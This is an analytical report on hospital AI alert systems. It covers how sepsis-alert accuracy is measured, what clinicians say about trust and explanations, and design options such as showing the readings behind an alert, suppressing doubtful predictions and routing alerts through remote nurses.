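Hospitals and clinicians need to know how often past alerts were right, but treatment can make a correct alert look false. Suppose a model flags 100 patients, 30 of whom would develop severe sepsis without early treatment. If staff respond to the alerts and prompt antibiotics prevent ten of those cases, the records will show 20 cases and a positive predictive value (PPV) of 20%, even though the model identified 30 patients who needed help. Preventing more cases would lower the measured PPV further.

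An alert can also prompt care that is later counted as evidence that the alert was correct. Wong and colleagues counted a patient as having sepsis if a clinician had ordered a culture and given at least two doses of antibiotics, and the patient's organ function had worsened around the same time. For example, 20 of 100 alerts might be for patients who really have sepsis, and another ten for patients whose organs are failing for another reason, such as heart disease. If the alerts prompt doctors to order cultures and give antibiotics to those ten as a precaution, all ten meet the definition, and the PPV rises from 20% to 30%. The definition also excludes patients with sepsis who are never treated.

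Wong and colleagues acknowledge that this may have inflated the model's accuracy. They are partly reassured because sepsis was no more common after the four health systems switched to the second version than before. But all four had been using alerts from the first version until then, so the earlier figures could contain the same distortion. The comparison shows only that the new alerts did not make the distortion noticeably worse.

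A silent test avoids both problems because hidden alerts can't change what staff do. At Mass General Brigham, where the scores were hidden, the PPV at 60% sensitivity was 20%. This is within the 13% to 26% range that Wong and colleagues found with live alerts, which suggests that the distortion may be modest, though the hospitals differ in other ways. Returning to a silent test is hard once staff rely on a system. Wong and colleagues considered running both versions silently, but the hospitals depended on the alerts for patient care.

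Even when the alerts are hidden, an alert that is correct under one definition of sepsis can count as false under another. Dutta and colleagues applied three standard definitions to the same 198,494 hospital visits. They counted 5,832 cases under the definition used to train the model, 3,881 under the one for public-health surveillance and 2,366 under the one that US hospitals use for quality reporting.

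The same problem affects death rates. Dutta and colleagues mention a before-and-after study by Cull and colleagues in which the odds of a sepsis-related death fell by 44% after a hospital introduced alerts based on Epic's model. That study used billing codes to identify patients with sepsis, and alerts may lead staff to diagnose milder cases. If 20 of 100 patients with sepsis die, the death rate is 20%. Adding 50 mild cases with one death among them lowers the rate to 14% without saving any lives.

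Individual clinicians are less able than researchers to judge whether alerts are reliable, because they see few alerts and do not see what would have happened otherwise. A nurse who received 20 alerts could expect about three to be correct at Michigan's PPV and about five at Oregon's, a difference too small to notice. A doctor who dismisses an alert may later find out that the patient had sepsis, and TREWS users said that such experiences could persuade them to act on earlier warnings. Clinicians who follow every alert get the least evidence about whether they should, because when a patient receives antibiotics and stays well, the treatment can hide whether the alert was correct.

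## What clinicians say in surveys and interviews

Most clinicians see too few alerts to work out how reliable a system is, so they have to judge it on other grounds, which researchers have asked them about. Their answers can show how much they say they trust a system and whether they would be willing to use it, but not whether they rely on it appropriately, because a doctor who accepts too many wrong alerts usually doesn't know it.

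### When intensive-care staff want reasons

Rahman and colleagues interviewed seven doctors and seven nurses online between February and July 2024, and showed them two conflicting explanations for the same correct alert. All 14 worked in Australian intensive care. The alerts came from a prototype that predicts up to eight hours ahead that a patient will trigger the hospital's early warning score. None of the participants was using AI-based decision support at work. Eleven had experience with simpler tools, and the other three worked with paper charts.

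Half of the participants discussed when they would need an explanation, and most of these said it depended on how complicated the patient or the decision was. A pediatric nurse saw little need to explain a suggestion about which bed to use, but more need to explain a diagnosis of pneumonia that might be chronic lung disease. Two participants thought junior staff needed explanations most. Rahman and colleagues suggest that senior staff look for explanations mainly when the output surprises them.

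Twelve of the 14 said an alert's explanation should prompt them to review the patient, and that they would weigh it against information the software doesn't have. Ten wanted the explanation to show information they could act on, such as a trend in breathing rate, rather than routine facts such as length of stay. A long stay may accurately explain a high score, but a nurse can't treat it and probably already knew about it.

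Explanations were only one influence on trust. Eleven participants said they would trust a tool after using it repeatedly and seeing that it was right, and nine wanted evidence that it worked, preferably in a hospital like their own. *Needs and barriers of healthcare teams to implement real-time AI* (Barry, Purdue and colleagues, 2026) also reports that trust among staff in a US heart-surgery unit depended on consistently accurate predictions.

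Twelve of the Australians also said they would trust a tool more if it agreed with their own thinking. This is understandable, but it is a problem because an alert is most valuable when it is right and the clinician is wrong.

Rahman and colleagues conclude that explanations matter most when a tool is new and less once clinicians have seen it work. This fits what TREWS users said after using the system for at least six months. The Australian participants, however, were predicting how they would feel about a kind of tool they had not yet used.

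### Why conflicting explanations caused little concern

Each participant saw two patients. For the first, only one of the two explanation methods identified the vital sign that had triggered the alarm. For the second, both methods identified it but ranked it differently. Few participants minded the disagreement. Three said different pieces of evidence often lead to the same decision, and six trusted accurate predictions more than accurate explanations. A senior nurse would take an alert seriously "even if the explanation's not that great", because staff would still have to find out what was wrong with the patient.

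This attitude makes sense if the alert only has to bring someone to the bedside. A nurse will carry out much the same examination whether told to worry about blood pressure or breathing. But the participants' tolerance depended on the alerts being accurate, and both alerts they saw were correct. In practice, a clinician who receives an alert doesn't know whether it is correct. If most alerts are false, as in Houston, a wrong explanation could send the nurse looking for the wrong problem, or a strange one could be a useful hint that the alert is false. The interviews didn't test either possibility.

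Three participants said that ambiguous factors could confuse them, and one senior doctor said that information out of context might be enough "to make me less certain". A neonatal specialist preferred the second method because "it fits with my ground truth". The published quotation doesn't identify the patient, but the second method missed the triggering vital sign for the first patient, so an explanation can evidently suit a doctor's thinking without being the better one.

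### How clinicians say they check an output

Darla, Miltz and colleagues (2026), in *Clinician Trust and Human Factors in AI-Enabled Clinical Decision Support*, surveyed 57 emergency and intensive-care clinicians at Emory Healthcare in Atlanta and interviewed 11 clinicians, six of them nurses. An emergency physician described the approach as "trust, but verify" and said the output has to make logical sense and have solid data behind it. A nurse who trusted AI "50%" went through the reasoning again and applied it to the patient.

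Others worried about the inputs. The emergency physician said that recorded vital signs contain a lot of "garbage", and the nurse wanted to know who had entered the original information. Clinicians can verify an alert's conclusion by working through the case again, even when the system gives only the alert. Verifying the basis by looking for bad readings is practical only if the alert identifies the readings that influenced it.

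Doctors at a public clinic in Singapore had a better opportunity to check the AI's output. For every chest X-ray, their software shows a heat map and a table of suspected abnormalities, and a radiologist later writes a report. *Primary Care Doctors’ Perspectives and Experiences With a Chest X-Ray AI Triage* (Kuang, Fong and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews with 20 doctors who had used the software with patients. They compared its output with their own reading and with the radiologist's report, so they regularly found out whether it had been right. Users of sepsis alerts rarely get such clear feedback.

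The heat map helped these doctors when it highlighted a single area. One said it was impossible to make a decision when "the whole heat map lights up". The clinic had lowered the software's threshold to avoid missing disease, and over about ten weeks the software classed 70% of X-rays as abnormal. Some doctors therefore preferred to wait for the radiologist before acting on an abnormal result. Another doctor said a patch of pneumonia would light up even if it was getting better, because the software doesn't compare the image with earlier ones. The doctors who got the most from the tool were already confident at reading X-rays, and they are also the best able to check it.

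Some doctors in the Netherlands checked how an AI system behaved by changing the inputs and watching the output. Mingels, Piehl and colleagues (2026) call this "tinkering" in *Investigating Context in How Clinicians Make Sense of AI*, a reanalysis of 2024 interviews with eight hospital clinicians and eight AI experts. For an unusually fit 80-year-old, one doctor would enter an age of 70 to see how a fitter patient might respond to the treatment.

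This is a manual version of the method TREWS uses to choose its stars, and it reveals something about the model's basis without a built-in explanation. It can also mislead. If the model already uses other measures of fitness, entering a lower age counts the patient's good health twice. A doctor could also keep adjusting the inputs until the answer looked right. Doctors can't adjust the inputs when an alert takes its data straight from the record and shows only a message.

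### Guidance on acting

The Dutch clinicians cared more about how to interpret and act on an output than about the model's inner workings. They wanted to know the system's limits, which patients it suited and how much weight to give it against their own judgment. The AI experts emphasized performance metrics and technical settings more. One expert said that doctors know a higher AUROC is better and that 0.5 is random, but that their understanding stops there.

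The first analysis of the same interviews, *Understanding Clinicians’ Informational Needs for AI-Driven Clinical Decision Support Systems*, reports that clinicians wanted to know which patients the developers had trained the model on, how many, and which patients the developers had left out. They also wanted error rates in familiar terms, such as false positives. Of three documents they saw, they preferred the first page of a "Model Facts" sheet, the format the Duke team used for Sepsis Watch.

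Most of this is general information about the model, but a doctor can use some of it to judge a single output. If the developers excluded pregnant women, for example, a doctor with a pregnant patient has good reason to doubt the prediction. The doctor can check this in seconds, without an explanation of how the model produced the prediction.

Mingels and colleagues question the first analysis's assumption that more and better information would lead to safe use. The clinicians' desire for information is unsurprising, because the interviewer had asked what information they wanted. Most of them also said they lacked the expertise or resources to assess a system themselves, so they relied on its developers and on review boards. One clinician wanted AI tools to go through staged trials as drugs do, which is close to what supporters of Holm's Validation View propose.

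### Trust, willingness and reliance

In early 2024, Din and colleagues surveyed 133 UK radiologists and neurologists about a tool that would decide the order in which radiologists read brain MRI scans. Ward reports in *How do clinicians perceive use of AI to triage brain MRI?* that only 18% felt confident that AI tools could support them effectively, but 71% preferred AI triage to the current system. These answers are compatible because hospitals in the survey typically read scans in order of arrival within broad categories, and a doctor can think software would improve on this without trusting it very much. Health Imaging's *Clinicians want AI to show its work* nevertheless presents the 71% as a measure of trust.

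The survey also showed participants heat maps from the tool. According to Diagnostic Imaging's *New Survey Explores Radiologist and Neurologist Comfort Level with AI Triage*, 60% said that the heat map increased their confidence in the tool, and 82% considered it important for the tool to give its reasoning. The two reports give different figures for how many would be comfortable with triage without a radiologist's input, 47% in Ward and 58% in Diagnostic Imaging. Most participants (61%) had never used AI in practice, so their answers weren't based on experience with it. The survey didn't measure whether the heat maps raised confidence more when the tool was right than when it was wrong, so it doesn't show whether they help clinicians judge when to rely on the tool.

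In the Emory survey, 79% of respondents agreed that understanding how AI generates its outputs increases their trust, while 47% agreed that AI provides reliable and accurate insights. Darla and colleagues interpret the difference as a sign that trust depends on transparency. But the two statements are about different things, and a person could easily agree with both or neither. The other 53% also didn't necessarily consider AI unreliable, since the median answer was neutral.

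Trust varied with the patient's condition, with 75% saying they would trust AI for stable patients on a ward, 47% for deteriorating patients and 44% for the critically ill. Clinicians therefore report the least trust in the situations for which hospitals buy sepsis and deterioration alerts. Low trust didn't always mean unwillingness to take AI advice, though. Five of the interviewees considered the case of a man in septic shock, and they were more open to AI advice on the later, harder treatment decisions than on the first fluids and antibiotics, which follow a protocol.

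The VA radiologists surveyed by Del Gaizo had used software to detect brain bleeds in their routine work, so their answers can be compared with its performance record. Of the 65 who responded, 51% trusted the software when it agreed with them and 3% when it didn't. It was reasonable to reject most of the flags they disagreed with, since about four in five flags were false. But only 32% agreed that the software identified most bleeds, although it caught about three-quarters of them, according to the program's records. The false flags seem to have led radiologists to underestimate how many bleeds it caught.

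People are also unreliable at reporting their own automation bias. Only 6% of the VA radiologists said they looked less carefully at a scan after the software labeled it negative. In Bernstein's experiment, a false "Normal" label made radiologists miss far more cancers. The readers and tasks were different, so the VA radiologists may have been more careful, but some may not have noticed a change or may not have wanted to admit it. Del Gaizo warns that a survey can't establish whether AI changes how radiologists diagnose.

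### What a wish for explanations is evidence of

Much of the research on explanations measures whether clinicians say they trust the software more. The review *How Explainable Artificial Intelligence Can Increase or Decrease Clinicians’ Trust in AI* covers seven studies of medical imaging. Four linked explanations with greater perceived trust, two found little or no effect, and one was unclear. An explanation would succeed by this measure even if it persuaded people to accept wrong answers, as GPT-4V's did with lay people.

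Survey respondents can also say that transparency matters without giving anything up for it. All 57 respondents at Emory rated it important or very important, but eight of the 11 interviewees preferred a mock alert that didn't mention AI, partly because they were tired of the term. (The mock alerts also differed in other ways.) A Dutch clinician said people wouldn't look much at references to the research behind a model because they don't have endless time. Asking clinicians to choose between an explanation and fewer false alarms would reveal more about how much they value each.

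Clinicians may have good reasons for wanting an explanation other than checking the alert. It can help them learn, justify a decision to a colleague or feel less exposed. A third of the VA radiologists felt legally vulnerable when they overrode the software. An explanation might ease that worry without improving diagnostic accuracy.

Still, some clinicians ask for information that would help them check a prediction. Kelly, Bhardwaj and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating How Clinicians Form Trust in an AI-Based Mental Health Model*, interviewed Danish psychologists as they tried software that suggests which disorder to treat. The psychologists valued seeing how uncertain the prediction was and which answers counted for and against it. This information can give users reason to doubt a prediction, whereas Grad-CAM leaves out the evidence against a diagnosis. Surgeons in *Exploring clinician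 interpretability of AI decision support systems for surgical anatomy recognition* rated heat maps the least effective of several kinds of explanation. One complained that a map shows where the AI is looking "but not whether it's confident about its predictions".

### What experiments miss

Experiments usually give one person a finished display and a case to solve. In interviews, clinicians describe problems that occur before and after that moment. Some VA radiologists said the software's output arrived too late to be useful, a problem that no explanation would have solved. Hospital clinicians in *Qualitative Study of Inpatient Hospital Medicine Interruptive Alerts and Clinical Decision Support* complained of alerts that were technically accurate but irrelevant to the patient. An experiment would probably score such alerts as correct.

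Alerts also affect how colleagues argue. A junior doctor in Australia expected them to become "bargaining chips" within the team, because people trust data more than someone's gut feeling. A nurse who thinks a patient looks well may therefore struggle to persuade a doctor who has just received an alert, especially if neither can see what triggered it.

Interviews can also reveal misunderstandings that an accuracy score would not show. One of the Singapore doctors felt reassured by a briefing that described the software's sensitivity as "quite high", and took this to mean that an X-ray it called normal was very likely to be normal. The briefing was accurate, since sensitivity was 93.2% in the clinic's own validation, but about 9% of the X-rays that the software called normal were abnormal.

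## Design choices for what to show, when and to whom

In May 2025, Duke University Hospital began paging the charge nurse of its response team whenever a model predicts that a patient will deteriorate. According to the wording published by DIHI, Duke's institute for health innovation, each page includes the patient's record number and bed, the time of the calculation, and a warning that the patient "is at HIGH risk of deterioration in the next 12 hours". The nurse gets about nine of these pages a day.

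The alert contains almost the minimum information possible. The nurse can verify its conclusion by reading the chart and seeing the patient, but cannot verify its basis. The message takes little work to build and seconds to read, so the nurse's searching accounts for nearly all of the effort. DIHI and the nurses are considering adding flags that suggest why the patient may be getting worse.

### What to add to the message

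The simplest addition to an alert is a list of the readings that raised the score, with the time each was taken. The nurse can then check whether each reading was accurate, is still current or has a harmless cause. The times matter because an afternoon score may depend on an early-morning blood test. The list takes up only a few lines on the screen, but a model with hundreds of inputs needs a method for choosing which ones to show, and different methods can select different readings.

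RWJBarnabas Health, a hospital group in New Jersey, already texts its rapid response teams the primary reason for an alert when a patient scores 60 or more out of 100 on the Epic Deterioration Index, according to Becker's. Rutgers Health's *RWJBarnabas Health and Rutgers Researchers Find AI Tool Helps Detect Patients* reports that deaths among high-risk patients at 11 hospitals fell from 23.1% to 18.6% after the alerts began. The share of these patients' stays in which a rapid response team was called rose from 25.3% to 37.5%. But the group trained its staff at the same time, and the researchers credit the whole program, so this before-and-after comparison can't show whether including the reason had any effect.

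An alert can also list the data the model is missing. Software often produces a score despite gaps in the data. For example, Brown, Wrenn and colleagues (2026) entered missing vital signs as −1 when they built the emergency department models in *Auditor models to suppress poor artificial intelligence predictions*. A nurse who sees only the resulting score can't tell that a reading was missing. Early scores from Epic's sepsis model are unreliable until a blood count comes back, so if the alert included the words "no blood count yet", the nurse would know to distrust the score and which test to chase. Adding this takes almost no extra work, because the software already has to handle the empty fields.

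An alert could distinguish between asking for more information about the patient and handing the case to a clinician, as *Decide, Ask, or Defer* (2026) does for language models, since "send a blood count" and "see this patient now" call for different responses. A fixed list of required inputs is probably a safer way to catch missing information than relying on a language model to notice it. In a psychiatric test, *Ask Before You Diagnose* (2026), most models gave a diagnosis in over 60% of the cases that experts thought contained too little information, even though the instructions allowed them to abstain. One model that abstained more readily also abstained in nearly 60% of the cases that contained enough information.

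Duke's page should show a number beside the word "HIGH". At another of its hospitals, Duke plans to set the thresholds for "critical", "high" and "medium" according to the model's performance there and the number of patients the nurses can handle, so the same word could mean different risks at the two hospitals. Showing the local positive predictive value (PPV) at the alert threshold would remove the ambiguity. Stanford's hospital uses the same Epic index as RWJBarnabas but set its threshold at 65. According to *Effectiveness of an Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Intervention for Detecting Clinical Deterioration*, the PPV and the sensitivity at that score were both 20% in a local test. A nurse who saw "65 out of 100" without this information would probably guess a risk much higher than 20%.

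The local PPV helps a nurse decide how much effort to put into checking an alert, but it is the same for every alert, so it can't separate the true ones from the false ones. Reporting it for a narrower band of scores would help a little. The main drawback is upkeep, because somebody has to count outcomes, choose a definition of deterioration and repeat the work whenever the software changes. Successful treatment will also make some correct alerts look false.

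For a scan, the most useful detail to add to an alert is the location of the finding. In the brain-scan experiment, marking the location made readers less likely to reject correct advice.

Software that draws on written notes can link each statement to its source passage. Ko (2026) recommends such traceability for generative AI, and attention to thresholds, calibration and alert burden for predictive tools, but doesn't report a test of either. A link makes some errors easy to catch. If an alert cites "pneumonia" and the linked note reads "no sign of pneumonia", the doctor can dismiss that reason at once. A link is less useful against omissions, because the doctor would have to read the rest of the record to find a passage the software missed. It also can't show whether the note was right.

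### Comparable cases in place of reasons

Another option is to show the clinician what the suggested diagnosis looks like in other patients. In *2-Factor Retrieval for Improved Human-AI Decision Making in Radiology*, Solomon, Jalilian and colleagues (2024) tested a display that places the patient's chest X-ray beside four from people in whom physicians have confirmed the condition the AI suggests. The two factors are the software's ability to retrieve suitable examples and the physician's ability to recognize a match. If the AI suggests a collapsed lung, for instance, the physician can find the edge of the lung in the examples and look for the same edge in the patient's X-ray. This helps the physician verify the AI's conclusion without seeing the basis for it.

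The experiment included 69 physicians, 25 of them radiologists. Each read 12 X-rays and chose from 14 answers for each one. They had no AI for three X-rays, only the AI's diagnosis for three, the diagnosis with an optional heat map for three, and the diagnosis with the four examples for three. Solomon and colleagues selected the X-rays so that the AI diagnosed two-thirds of them correctly. The table shows how often the physicians were right.

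| Display | When the AI was right | When the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 45% | 24% |
| Diagnosis only | 64% | 27% |
| Diagnosis and heat map | 65% | 25% |
| Diagnosis and four examples | 69% | 27% |

Solomon and colleagues report an overall accuracy of 70% with the examples, but that figure matches the accuracy on cases where the AI was right. Averaged over all cases, accuracy was about 55% with the examples and 52% with the diagnosis alone. The confidence intervals overlap widely, so this three-point gap could easily be chance.

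The examples also didn't help physicians catch the AI's mistakes. When the AI was wrong, physicians did about as well as they did without it, so Solomon and colleagues think they relied on their own expertise. But their unaided accuracy was only 24%, so it could not have fallen much, which was also the problem with the skin-photograph experiment. The examples may have failed partly because they all show the suggested disease, so a physician can see that the patient fits it but not that the patient fits another disease better. Adding a few examples of the most likely alternative might help, though physicians would have more images to study.

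The most promising result was among physicians who had little confidence in their answer, who were right about 30% of the time with the examples and about 15% with the diagnosis alone. However, each physician saw each display only three times, so those figures must be based on few readings.

### Waiting until the clinician has looked

An alert has to arrive before the clinician looks at the patient or scan, but the location and the reasons can come later. An experiment described in AuntMinnie's *Initially hiding CAD findings could improve mammography* suggests why a delay might help. Trafton Drew and colleagues at the University of Utah asked 30 students to search for a letter T among Ls and misshapen Ts in images that stood in for mammograms. Computer-aided detection (CAD) software marked suspected targets. The students were much less likely to find a T if the software had missed it, and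 the effect was stronger when only 10% of the images contained a T than when half did.

Another 31 students used a version that gave its opinion on a spot only after they had clicked on it. The software's misses no longer affected their performance. This version gave a small but significant benefit when targets were rare, and none when they were common. That is encouraging because cancer is far rarer in breast screening than the Ts were in either condition, but the result may not hold for radiologists, since the participants were students looking for letters.

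One practical reason to use artificial images is that researchers know where every target is. *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers* points out that trials in real screening can't count the cancers that readers miss unless those cancers show up later.

With this design, the software gives a second opinion on spots the reader has picked but can't point out any the reader has missed. A compromise is to show every mark after the reader has finished searching.

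Many breast radiologists seem to prefer AI marks that appear after they have completed their own review. In *Breast radiologists interested in using AI, but with a catch*, Allegretto reports on a survey in which Nathaniel Hendrix and colleagues invited 150 radiologists to choose between hypothetical AI tools, giving up one feature to get another, and 66 responded. Allegretto gives a probability of 92.5% for the preference for later marks, a figure that appears to come from a statistical model of the choices and not from a count of radiologists. The respondents also preferred a tool with 94% sensitivity that marks fewer than a quarter of examinations.

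Between 26% and 33% of respondents were enthusiastic about AI but would be put off by a tool without the features they wanted. Timing could therefore affect whether radiologists adopt a product. The survey didn't measure whether radiologists read more accurately when the marks come later.

A delayed mark would suit a radiologist who has already searched a flagged scan independently and found nothing. In the earlier stroke example, a second search of such scans took about two hours for each additional blockage found. Spending a minute checking the mark on each scan instead would cut that to about 11 minutes.

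Showing the basis on request is a middle option between showing it at once and delaying it. It adds no clutter for people who don't want it, and the hospital can record how often staff open it. But clinicians who trust the alert too much have little reason to open it, so those who most need the information may be the least likely to see it. In the X-ray experiment by Han and colleagues, a card that readers could open made little difference to how often they rejected wrong advice. Making the software wait for the clinician's own answer is harder to skip because it is more intrusive.

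### Hiding doubtful predictions

If clinicians can't tell which outputs are unreliable, the software could withhold those outputs. Brown and colleagues tested this with an "auditor", a second model that predicts when the first is likely to be wrong or uncertain. Clinicians don't see the predictions that the auditor flags.

The researchers used emergency-department records from Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Nashville and a hospital in Boston. One model predicted at triage which patients would die or need intensive care, and the other predicted at discharge who would return within 30 days. No clinicians took part. The researchers took the original decisions from the records and simulated how doctors would respond to the AI. The simulated doctors changed their minds only when the AI rated a patient as sicker than they had. In those cases, they always changed their minds for certain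 patients, such as those who were elderly or had several chronic conditions, and 20% of the time for the rest.

The table gives the AUROC (0.5 is chance) for each arrangement. The last column shows the best of the three auditors.

| Task | Clinician alone | Model alone | All predictions shown | Doubtful ones hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Triage, Nashville | 0.772 | 0.868 | 0.796 | 0.784 |
| Triage, Boston | 0.804 | 0.881 | 0.837 | 0.811 |
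| Discharge, Nashville | 0.905 | 0.814 | 0.814 | 0.914 |
| Discharge, Boston | 0.927 | 0.829 | 0.821 | 0.917 |

Clinicians outperformed the model at discharge, but seeing every prediction lowered their performance to roughly the model's level. Hiding the doubtful predictions prevented nearly all of that harm. At triage, where the model was better, hiding predictions eliminated half of the benefit in Nashville and about four-fifths in Boston. A hospital therefore needs to know whether its clinicians or its model is better at a task before it hides any predictions.

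Suppression could also be unfair if the auditor mostly hides predictions for one group of patients. Brown and colleagues measured fairness by averaging the gaps between two groups in true-positive and false-positive rates. For example, if a system detects 80% of the sick patients in one group and 74% in the other, and wrongly flags 10% and 14% of the healthy patients, the gaps of six and four points average five. With the realistic models, hiding doubtful predictions was often fairer than showing everything. But when clinicians were better than the model, they were at least as fair on their own.

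The simulation couldn't test an important danger, that doctors might relax when no prediction appears, because its doctors never accepted reassurance from the AI. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025) found signs of this problem in an experiment where real clinicians decided how to treat simulated patients with respiratory failure. When a prediction was likely to mislead them, the display withheld it and showed that the AI had abstained. This reduced the harm from automation bias overall, but it also led clinicians to leave more patients without a treatment they needed.

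Suppressing uncertain predictions is a poor choice for sepsis, where a missed case can be fatal. An alert system already shows nothing for patients below its threshold. If it also showed nothing when a prediction was too uncertain, the nurse couldn't tell those patients from the low-risk ones. A message such as "not assessed" would separate the two groups, although the clinicians in the experiment got a similar notice and still undertreated patients.

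### Giving the first check to someone else

Hospitals can also change who receives the alert. Kaiser Permanente's Advance Alert Monitor predicts which patients on a ward in its Northern California hospitals will die there or need an unplanned transfer to intensive care. In a pilot at two hospitals, clinicians could see the scores on their dashboards. Paulson, Dummett and colleagues (2020), in *What Do We Do After the Pilot Is Done?*, describe how Kaiser removed these displays before extending the program to 19 more hospitals. Checking an alert now takes several people:

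1. A specially trained nurse at a remote site sees the alert and reviews the patient's chart.
2. The remote nurse contacts a rapid-response nurse at the hospital, and they go over the case together.
3. The rapid-response nurse assesses the patient and contacts the physician.
4. The physician decides on treatment, which may include intensive care or a palliative care consultation.
5. The remote nurse follows the chart to make sure that the staff have responded.

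AHRQ's *Advance Alert Monitor Program* (2023) adds that the rapid-response nurse has three hours to act. It also says the remote nurse passes on an alert only if the chart review supports it, whereas Paulson and colleagues don't mention any filtering. A strict filter would discard some of the earliest warnings, because a patient who will deteriorate in ten hours may have a reassuring chart now.

Remote review allows a low alert threshold without overwhelming ward staff. *Automated Identification of Adults at Risk for In-Hospital Clinical Deterioration* (Escobar, Liu and colleagues, 2020) describes a system that alerts at a 12-hour risk of 8%. At that risk, about eleven out of twelve patients won't deteriorate in the next 12 hours. Even so, the model detects only 49% of deteriorations, so ward staff can't treat the absence of a call as a sign of safety.

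Escobar and colleagues compared 15,487 hospital stays in which a patient reached the threshold with the program running and 28,462 in which a patient reached it without the program. Within 30 days, 15.8% of patients had died with the program and 20.4% without it. After adjustment for how sick the patients were, the risk of death was 16% lower with the program (95% confidence interval 10% to 22%). Fewer patients needed intensive care, and survivors went home sooner. If the program caused the whole estimated difference of 3.8 percentage points, it prevented about one death for every 26 patients who triggered an alert.

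The hospitals started the program at different times, so a general improvement in care is less likely to explain the result. But Kaiser didn't assign patients at random, and Escobar and colleagues couldn't find consistent changes in treatment that would account for the lower mortality. They can't rule out a broader change in hospital culture. The study also compared the whole program with usual care, so it doesn't show that hiding the scores from ward staff was better than displaying them.

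The arrangement is expensive. According to AHRQ, Kaiser dedicated the equivalent of 4.2 full-time nurses per hospital to rapid response, which at 40 hours a week is exactly one nurse on duty around the clock. The remote nurses, shared by 21 hospitals, are an additional cost. Paulson and colleagues put the volume at about 16,000 alerts a year, or two per hospital per day. The rapid-response nurses also visit other high-risk patients.

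Routing the alert through a nurse doesn't reveal the model's reasons, but the physician hears from someone who has examined the patient and can answer questions, which is considerably better than a one-line pager message. Smaller hospitals could get part of the benefit by sending alerts to an existing rapid response team, as RWJBarnabas does.

### One sepsis alert on three screens

In this invented example, a model produces a sepsis alert at 14:00 for a 71-year-old man two days after bowel surgery. The biggest contributor to the alert is a breathing rate of 30, which a nursing assistant recorded at 13:40. His last lactate result is from 07:10, and today's blood count isn't back. At this hospital, one in five such alerts is right.

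| Design | What the ward receives | What the recipient can check |
|---|---|---|
| Bare alert | "High risk of sepsis, bed 12" | The patient and the whole chart |
| Alert with its basis | The same, plus the breathing rate and lactate with their times, "no blood count today" and "1 in 5 correct here" | The patient, the chart and each listed reading |
| Screened alert | A visit from a rapid-response nurse, after a remote nurse has seen the second screen and reviewed the chart | The patient, with a colleague who knows the chart |

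When the alert comes without an explanation, the ward nurse doesn't know what to look for. She takes a full set of vital signs, finds little wrong and can't tell whether she has missed what the model detected.

The second screen lets her check the basis within a minute or two. She remembers that at 13:40 the man had just walked back from the bathroom, so she counts his breathing again and gets 18, which removes the main reason for the alert. Stopping there would be risky, because other inputs also contributed to the score, and a patient with a normal breathing rate can still have an infection. The line about the blood count gives her something to do next. If this hospital silenced repeat alerts for six hours, as Duke does, and she closed the alert too soon, she might not get another until 20:00, even if his score kept rising.

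With the third design, the remote nurse doesn't know about the walk, but she reads the chart and finds the surgeon's note from that morning, which mentions a possible leak from the bowel. The ward nurse came on duty at noon and hasn't read it. When the rapid-response nurse arrives, the two of them know about both the walk and the note, and they ask the surgeon to come. The third design works best for this patient, though it takes longer and needs two more nurses. If the surgeon had written nothing, the second screen would have done nearly as well for much less money.

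### Matching the design to the decision

For an urgent finding that is visible on a scan, the best design is an immediate alert that marks the location and goes to the person who can act on it. A stroke specialist alerted by phone has one artery to check, so having to search first would only use up time. The radiologist who reads the whole scan should see the mark after finishing an independent search. In the United States, triage software can't mark the image, so a developer would have to seek clearance for detection software to offer either version.

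An urgent forecast should go to someone with time to examine the patient. The message should contain the main readings with their times, any important missing inputs and the local PPV. The evidence is stronger for the choice of recipient than for the message contents, because Kaiser's results support using a response team. The case for the contents rests mostly on reasoning, but they take little effort to include and help the nurse catch a bad reading. A long ranking of variables would be less useful, since the nurse has to assess the patient regardless. Hiding uncertain forecasts is risky here because staff may take silence as reassurance.

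When a recommendation isn't urgent, such as whether to order a follow-up scan in six months, the doctor has time to check it. The doctor can record a plan before seeing the software's suggestion, which takes a few seconds, and then open the linked passages or comparable cases if the two disagree. Suppression is also more reasonable here, provided that the hospital has shown that its doctors outperform the model and the screen makes clear when the software has given no opinion.
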